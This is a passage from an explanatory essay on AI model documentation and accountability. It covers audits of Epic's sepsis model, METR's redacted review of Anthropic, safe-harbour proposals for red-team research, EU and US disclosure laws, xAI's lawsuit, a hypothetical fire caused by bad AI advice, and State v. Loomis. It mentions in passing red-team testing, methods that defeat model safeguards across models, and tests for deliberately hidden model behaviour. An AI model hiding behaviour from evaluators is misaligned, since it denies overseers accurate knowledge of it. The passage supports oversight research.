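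The outside researchers could test the model without its weights by comparing its scores with patients' records. Explaining the poor results took more information. Wong and colleagues point out that the model used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the model could get credit for a warning that gave the doctor no new information. An outsider who saw only the scores would have had trouble discovering this. Wong and colleagues also suspect that Epic had judged the model against labels that were not clinical definitions of sepsis.

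Epic released a second version in 2022. It used a different type of model, adopted a standard clinical definition of sepsis, and let each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, including 7,401 with sepsis. The old version kept scoring the same patients in the background, which made the comparison unusually fair. The new version was better at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

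Epic had found an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version in its own tests at three sites. This time the developer's figures held up, and the AUC was above 0.86 at two of the four health systems. The paper cites a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees as its source for Epic's figures. A model card would have been easier to use for a hospital deciding whether to buy the model.

Even a correct AUC leaves out much of what a hospital needs to know. Wong and colleagues set the alarm threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases. Between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis, so most alarms were false. The threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so using Emory's threshold at Michigan would have missed many more patients with sepsis. Hospitals would have needed to test the system locally even if Epic had documented this variation, but they would have known why.

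The figures also leave out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and they excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis in that time. This removed 30% of the cases at Michigan. Counting them as misses would reduce the share that the model caught there from 60% to about 42%. Doing so may be too harsh, since doctors might have recognised sepsis in those patients without help, but a hospital would want to know about the exclusion.

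A field audit can also be slow to take effect. In August 2025, almost three years after the second version came out, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it for live predictions. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

Hospitals could audit Epic's model because it predicts one event, sepsis, and they can check within days whether it occurred. A general-purpose model writes letters, code and advice, and often nobody records whether its answers were right. The sepsis studies are good evidence that outsiders can measure a model's ordinary accuracy without inside access if they have reliable records of outcomes. They don't show whether outsiders can detect deliberately hidden behaviour, which the laboratory exercises test.

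### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, recently had far more access than the hospitals, but it could publish much less of its evidence. It wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If new models arrive faster, the company and outsiders have less time to find out whether the models are safe.

About two and a half full-time staff worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more than it had expected, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

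Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. They guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration, but said this estimate was substantially uncertain.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also included a table of the important evidence it could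 not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists this evidence as intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Readers can still check part of the argument, because METR published its analysis of a score that combines many benchmarks. In the main version, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Outsiders can run similar tests on Anthropic's released models to see whether the trend continues, but they can't check the scores of unreleased models or the evidence for the 80%. The public numbers are consistent with both a modest and a dramatic acceleration, so a reader who accepts "about twice" is mostly trusting METR.

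One reason to trust METR is that it has published criticism of Anthropic before, which an evaluator that only wanted to please the company would be unlikely to do. In May, after seeing non-public material, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR objected in particular to a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

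The assessment also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it believed internally. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa points out that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two and a figure above two described as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

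The public sentence was not false, but a reader could easily have imagined a figure of 1.5. The difference mattered because Anthropic uses an early warning threshold for this risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Querying the models could not have revealed the difference between the two versions of the report.

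METR's access was still seriously limited. According to Brinsa, the evaluators worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. They had to trust the scores in Anthropic's records, whereas any customer can run a test on a released model. Accounts from inside a company can also mislead. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since a researcher who sets up experiments quickly may still have to wait for the results.

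Anthropic also had some control over the questions. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities, but Anthropic dropped this check partway through, before METR reached any conclusion. METR disclosed this, along with a possible conflict of interest. One member of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without such ties reviewed that person's work. METR took no payment apart from free use of the models. It acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

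These terms were much better than those OpenAI gave the researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI limited those researchers to seven agreed questions. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic argued that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, but that outside evaluators can examine the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions.

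A committee of British MPs has since asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. On December 4, Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused. White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day. He recognised the case for not publishing the redacted material, but argued that Anthropic could still show the committee the full report in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11.

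Byrne has the stronger argument. Anthropic says it worries that other developers will learn how to go faster, and a parliamentary committee is not a developer, though every additional reader does increase the risk of a leak. But MPs who read the report would mostly learn what evidence METR had relied on. A second team of specialists would need to work through the same data to check whether METR interpreted it correctly. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second team might well reach a different number.

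### Testing without an invitation

Companies invite few researchers in, so most use an ordinary account and are bound by the same terms of service as everyone else. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined how those terms affect red teaming, which is testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. It found that leading companies' terms prohibited independent research into most of the sensitive flaws. The bans are meant to stop misuse, but they also restrict good-faith research. Companies had already suspended some researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

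Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers choose milder topics than they otherwise would, or share a serious finding only with close contacts. Losing an account can also end a researcher's other projects that depend on it. Some companies run access programmes for outside researchers, but applicants without connections may never hear back, and the paper reports a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped.

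This testimony comes from informal discussions among the paper's 23 authors and their colleagues, all of whom work in the field and would benefit from the changes they propose. It is good evidence that the problems occur, but without a proper survey of auditors it cannot show how many studies the terms have prevented. The researchers who gave up the most may not have taken part in the discussions. The paper describes the terms as they stood in March 2024.

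Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two commitments. A legal safe harbour would commit them not to take legal action against people who do research in good faith and follow agreed rules for disclosing what they find. A technical safe harbour would protect those researchers' accounts from suspension. Computer security has a partial precedent. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge good-faith researchers in that field.

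A criminal could claim to be a researcher to get these protections. The legal promise can be kept from criminals fairly well, because a company can look at what the person did with the results before deciding whether it applies. Protecting accounts is harder, since the company has to decide while the suspicious requests are still arriving. Longpre and colleagues suggest that it could let trusted universities or non-profits approve researchers' accounts in advance, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. Approval in advance is safer for the company, but it could exclude independent researchers with no institution behind them. Those researchers could also use an appeal, but the suspension would interrupt their work.

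Even if a safe harbour protected their accounts, researchers could not tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it, and the model might change before they finished. They would need documentation or some inside access to deal with either problem. Researchers studying an anonymous model cannot even get the legal promise, because they don't know which company to ask.

Researchers who find a flaw need to report it to someone who can act on it. In the 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems and called on companies to run disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of flaw and protect the people who report them. Computer security has had disclosure programmes for years, but they mostly deal with break-ins, so they might not cover a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice.

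The group's third request was for a shared system that passes each report to every company the flaw might affect. Such a system is useful because a method that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others, and because many products run on the same model. But it depends on knowing which products run on which model. When Cursor launched Composer 2, a researcher who had found a flaw in Kimi K2.5 would have known to tell Moonshot but would have had no reason to warn Cursor.

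## What laws and contracts require, and who answers for harm

Cursor could leave Kimi K2.5 out of its launch announcement because AI developers have mostly decided for themselves what to publish. The European Union and several American states now limit that choice, but their laws differ in which developers they cover and are poorly suited to anonymous models.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act has the widest reach. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. The table shows what a model's provider owes different readers. It draws on the official text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page and on the minimum contents listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* and the European Commission's *Annex XII*.

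| Reader | What the provider must supply | Minimum contents |
|---|---|---|
| The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Technical documentation | Design choices, training methods, the origin and amount of data, computing power, energy use and test results |
| Companies that build an AI system on the model | Documentation for integration | Intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, number of parameters, input limits, licence, and the type and provenance of the data |
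| The public | A summary of the training content | Set by the AI Office's template |

Article 53 entitles companies that build on a model to know its architecture and number of parameters, both of which OpenAI withheld for GPT-4. The list of what they must receive doesn't mention test results, although the documents must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The provider may also protect its trade secrets, so the two sides could easily disagree about how much it must disclose. A hospital that buys a finished product has no right under Article 53 to either set of documents and has to ask the company that sold it.

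The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to help providers comply. It includes a Model Documentation Form, which combines the two lists and shows whether each entry is meant for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which does not contain the form.

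Providers use the template for the public summary to report their name and contact details, the size of the training data in broad ranges, the names of large public datasets, and the web domains from which they collected the most content. Providers outside the EU generally have to appoint a representative in the EU before offering a model there. A provider that followed these rules would find it very hard to stay anonymous.

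Under the Act, a business that supplies a model for free is still putting it on the market, and Ox Alpha's listing recommended it for production work. These facts would have weakened any argument from Z.ai that Ox Alpha was still exempt as a model used for research, development or prototyping before going on the market. Providers of open-source models do not have to give documents to regulators or builders unless the model poses systemic risk. However, that exemption requires public weights, which Z.ai had not yet released.

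The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these providers on August 2, 2026, 18 days before Ox Alpha appeared. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and order the provider to withdraw it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026, did not change these duties; the European Commission's page for Article 53 includes the amendments and shows no change to the article. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Omnibus postponed the rules for many high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to 2027 and 2028. Those rules require more detailed documents about a finished product, so an employer choosing a tool to rank applicants will have to wait longer for those documents. The AI Office now also has sole responsibility for systems built by the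 developer of the underlying model, according to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

### California, New York and Illinois

The American state laws are narrower. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly concern catastrophic risk, which both define as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. California's AB 2013 concerns training data. The table compares the laws using the SB 53 text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

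| | SB 53 (California) | AB 2013 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use | Same as SB 53 |
| Documents due | A transparency report by launch; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments and publish a safety framework | A summary of the training data, before launch | Same as SB 53, plus a filing on large developers' identity and ownership |
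| Serious incidents | Report to the state within 15 days | No duty | Report to the state within 72 hours |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, security and legal compliance | No provision | Same as SB 53 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | None of its own | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a developer that redacts a document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. New York cut its fines to a tenth of their original level in March 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The fines apply only to large developers, and even the smallest of these, with revenue just above $500 million, earns $1 million in less than 18 hours.

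Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is similar and takes effect at the start of 2027. It will also require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. This addresses a weakness of the other laws, which don't require anyone outside the company to check the developer's report.

SB 53 would have changed some of the 2025 cases. If Gemini 2.5 Pro was above the law's computing threshold, Google would now have to publish summaries of its risk assessments by launch instead of 22 days later. Google might reply that the release was experimental, because the law exempts making a model available "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it. The exemption makes sense when a developer gives a few outside testers early access. If it also covered a free public preview, developers could avoid the deadline by calling each launch a test.

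The exception could matter for anonymous models too. A transparency report has to include the developer's website and a way to contact it, so a maker that published one would give itself away. But many anonymous models are probably too small for SB 53 to apply. A common rule of thumb for the number of operations needed to train a model is

6 × active parameters × training tokens

GLM-5.3-Flash has 18 billion active parameters. If Z.ai had trained it on 50 trillion tokens, training would have taken about 5 × 10^24 operations, roughly a twentieth of the 10^26 threshold. Reaching the threshold would take more than 900 trillion tokens. Later training by trial and error also counts towards the total, but it would have to use many times more computation than the rest of the training to reach the threshold. So a model can attract more traffic than any other on OpenRouter and still be outside both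 states' frontier laws.

AB 2013 does cover models of that size. It has no minimum company size and applies to systems released since January 2022, including free ones, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The developer must post a summary of the training data on its website before it makes a system available to Californians, and again before any substantial update. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

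The list doesn't include the name of the underlying model. A company like Cursor that retrains somebody else's model could therefore describe its own data in full without telling customers which model it started from. Users of an anonymous model don't even know whose website to check.

AB 2013 sets no fine, but state lawyers are likely to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, according to Popular AI. That law allows public prosecutors to seek up to $2,500 per violation. The amount a company would owe for one missing summary depends on whether a court treated it as a single violation or as a separate violation for each user.

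### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

xAI sued California on December 29, 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, and posted a limited summary of its training data the next day. Its main argument concerns trade secrets, and xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) sets it out in full. A model is only as good as its data, so a developer gains an advantage by finding sources that its rivals do not use. If xAI had to name those sources, rivals could go and get them. The size of the datasets and the methods of cleaning them would also show competitors what they were missing.

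The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. A trade secret loses its value once it is public, and California offers no payment, so xAI contends that the state's disclosure law is an unconstitutional taking. It also argues that consumers care how a model performs rather than what data trained it, so only competitors would benefit from the disclosures.

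The Monsanto decision helps xAI less than this suggests. Monsanto had given the government data about its pesticides. The court found that the company could not reasonably expect secrecy for data it submitted after Congress had passed a law allowing disclosure, because it knew the terms and chose to sell its products anyway. xAI has a fair complaint about Grok-1 and Grok-2, which it released before California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024, but it released Grok-3 and Grok-4 afterwards.

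Some of the 12 topics are also much more sensitive than others. A competitor could use a list of unusual data sources, but would learn very little from knowing that a dataset contains personal information. xAI objects to the personal information topic only if California requires more than a yes or no answer.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general. xAI had described how AI companies compete but did not allege that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive, and it acknowledged in its complaint that many companies' datasets overlap. xAI can still provide these details, since courts often let parties file confidential evidence under seal.

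xAI also argued that the law violates its freedom of speech. Bernal thought it more likely that the summaries were commercial speech, which governments can regulate more easily. In the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he gives the example of a consumer who wants to know whether a model learned from certain medical data before relying on it. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point with more evidence, because high-level summaries might turn out to be of little use to consumers.

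xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI, and the law remains in force.

Conventus Law points out that AB 2013 has no trade-secret protections. A redaction clause like the one in SB 53 would have addressed much of xAI's complaint. Developers would probably have used it to remove the names of their data sources, which are among the most informative parts of the summary.

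### Whether the documents become a formality

Developers can also protect their secrets by writing very little. California's legislature considered requiring a description of each dataset before it settled on a "high-level summary". The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup asks whether a list of sources would now be enough, even if it did not show who supplied which dataset.

OpenAI's summary shows how general such a document can be. It covers the company's systems together and sorts their data into broad groups, such as public material, data from partners, information from users, and synthetic data. A researcher can't learn from it whether a public exam was in one model's training data, and an illustrator can't learn whether one of their drawings was. The basic transparency report under SB 53 could have as little detail, perhaps only a paragraph, because developers below the revenue threshold only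 have to give seven facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

Defenders of mandatory documents can say that false statements in them now carry liability. SB 53 and the RAISE Act prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers must not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. ZwillGen warns that misleading disclosures may lead to civil liability. A buyer therefore now has more reason to believe a developer that says outsiders tested its system for biological weapons risks.

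This reply is convincing for specific claims but not for vague ones. If a developer writes that it used "a range of internal and external evaluations", almost any testing would make the statement true. Liability may even encourage vagueness, since a company's lawyers can reduce the risk by cutting any sentence that someone could later disprove. The laws also exempt statements made reasonably and in good faith, and their ban on false statements covers only catastrophic risk and the safety frameworks. A false claim about how well a model summarises patients' notes would fall under ordinary rules on advertising and fraud.

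Safety frameworks have a similar weakness. Developers write the rules they must follow, so a cautious company could protect itself by promising less. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which accuses OpenAI of breaking its framework, told Forlini that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are".

A required list of contents makes it harder for providers to be vague. A provider filling in the European form, for example, must enter the number of parameters, which the AI Office can then compare with the company's records. California has not assigned any agency to check training summaries in a similar way before the public relies on them.

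### Documents as a condition of purchase

A buyer with enough money can ask for more than the law requires. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies what to get from companies selling them language models. The minimum was an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad answers. For some purchases, agencies could also ask how the company had trained and tested the model. The office advised agencies not to demand highly sensitive technical material such as weights.

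These instructions carried out a presidential order against ideological bias in AI that the government buys. The cards could also be useful for safety, though that was not the instructions' main purpose. The instructions make it hard for an agency to buy an anonymous model. But a developer can satisfy the minimum with a short card, so an agency that wants results for its own kind of work has to require them in the contract.

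Private buyers can also write such requirements into their contracts. A hospital could require the seller to name the model and its version, give 60 days' notice before changing it, provide results from tests on patients' notes, and pay for harm caused by faults it had concealed. If the seller broke one of these promises, the hospital could bring its own claim without waiting for an attorney general to act. A small company that accepts standard terms online can rarely negotiate these terms, and a company using a free preview has even less bargaining power.

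### A fire after bad advice

Suppose a California company sells an app that guides people through home repairs. The app sends their questions through a routing platform to an anonymous model, which is free during a two-week preview. The model tells one customer that they can replace the valve on a gas water heater without shutting off the gas. The resulting fire burns the customer's hands and destroys the kitchen. By the time the customer finds a lawyer, the preview has ended and the model's endpoint returns only an error.

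| Party | Documentation duties | Can the customer find it? | Evidence it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | A training-data summary under AB 2013; a transparency report only if the model is above the computing threshold | Only through the platform | Weights, versions, test results and perhaps the prompts |
| Platform | Probably none | Yes | The maker's or provider's identity, and a record of the request |
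| App company | Possibly a summary under AB 2013 | Yes | The question, the answer, its own instructions and its tests |

The app company is the easiest to sue. To win a negligence claim, the customer would have to prove that the company owed them reasonable care and failed to take it, and that this failure caused their injuries and losses. They wouldn't have to explain how the model produced the sentence. A saved copy of the conversation would prove what the app told them, and a fire investigator could connect that advice to the fire.

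Missing documentation would help the customer show that the company was careless. Their lawyer could ask what the company had read about the model before letting it answer questions about gas. Even if the company had tested 300 repair questions without a dangerous reply, the 3/n rule means the model could still have given ten dangerous answers a day at 1,000 such questions a day. A jury might well think that a reasonable company would have chosen a better-documented model or blocked questions about gas.

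The company could argue that the customer ignored a warning label on the heater, which might reduce the damages. It could not avoid liability by arguing that the AI had acted on its own, because California barred that defence from January 2026. In 2024, Air Canada suggested to a Canadian tribunal that it was not responsible for wrong information from the chatbot on its website. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

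The customer could also claim that the app was a defective product, which would not require proof of carelessness. American courts have not settled whether software that gives advice counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot from Character Technologies to go ahead, but did not decide whether the chatbot was defective.

Suing the maker is much harder. The customer could file a claim against an unnamed defendant and ask the court to make the platform reveal its supplier. The platform's promise of secrecy would not normally override a court order. But the supplier may only have licensed the model, so identifying the supplier might not identify the maker. If the maker were in China, serving legal papers could take months, and a California judgment might be hard to enforce there.

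The customer would then have to show that the fault was in the model. The app company might have given it bad instructions, or the platform might have sent the question to another model. An expert would want to put the same question to the same version hundreds of times, with and without the app's instructions, but outsiders can't do that after the preview closes. Any final version the maker later releases under its own name may answer differently. The original weights and logs would settle much of the dispute, but a maker that hasn't heard about the fire may have deleted them.

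The platform is the party least responsible for the answer, but it has the most useful information about who supplied it. It probably has no duty of its own to provide documentation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's law does not count companies as frontier developers if they only host or license other developers' models, and California's definition is similar. The customer could argue that the platform was negligent to recommend a model for production use while hiding who had made it. The platform would reply that it had no dealings with the customer and did not write the advice. It might also claim the immunity that American law gives online services for other people's content, though courts have not settled how that applies to AI-generated text.

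AB 2013 may apply to the app company, because the law defines a developer to include anyone who designs or produces an AI system for public use. The company could then have to disclose information about training data, even though it trained nothing and can't find out what the maker used. In the xAI case, Bernal left open whether a company has to make disclosures for systems that it licenses from others.

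The app company would probably pay for most of the harm. It might have negotiated a right to recover some of the money from a named supplier. Instead, it accepted the platform's terms, which offer little protection. It may also have broken those terms if, like OpenRouter's, they restrict use on behalf of third parties.

The same claim may soon be easier to prove in the EU. A new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court can order a company to disclose evidence, and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court can also ease the burden of proof when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

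Under the directive, an injured person who can't identify a responsible company in the EU can ask a distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that fails to answer within a month can be liable itself. If courts treated routing platforms as distributors of the models they offer, a platform would have to reveal the maker or risk having to pay for the damage.

### A secret score in a criminal court

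*State v. Loomis* (2016) shows how a court handled a dispute over a system when everyone knew who had made it but not how it worked. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the state used Northpointe's proprietary program COMPAS to estimate his risk of reoffending. It rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison.

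Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, because he could not challenge the score's accuracy while Northpointe kept its calculation secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the information that went into the score, which came from public records and his own answers. It also accepted that the score had not determined the sentence, since the judge had other reasons for it.

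Checking the inputs, however, would reveal only some errors. Loomis could check whether COMPAS had his age right, but not whether it gave age too much weight. He also could not test the program by changing one answer at a time, as any paying customer can with a language model.

The court limited how judges may use COMPAS. They may not rely on a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Reports containing the scores must include warnings that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, and that nobody had validated the program for Wisconsin's population. They must also state that some studies have raised questions about whether the program wrongly rates minority offenders as higher risk.

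These warnings resemble the limitations section of a model card, but they contain no measurements. A judge who learns that the program may exaggerate the risk for some groups can't tell whether to adjust a score slightly or ignore it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case. Yet the court had refused Northpointe's request to submit a brief.

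Loomis challenged the state's treatment of him and did not seek damages from Northpointe, so the decision doesn't settle what a private company must reveal to someone it has injured. In the water-heater case, if the maker had kept its test results and the court had jurisdiction over the maker, a judge could require it to show the results to the customer's experts under a confidentiality order. This would give the customer more information than Loomis received while protecting the maker's trade secrets from rivals.
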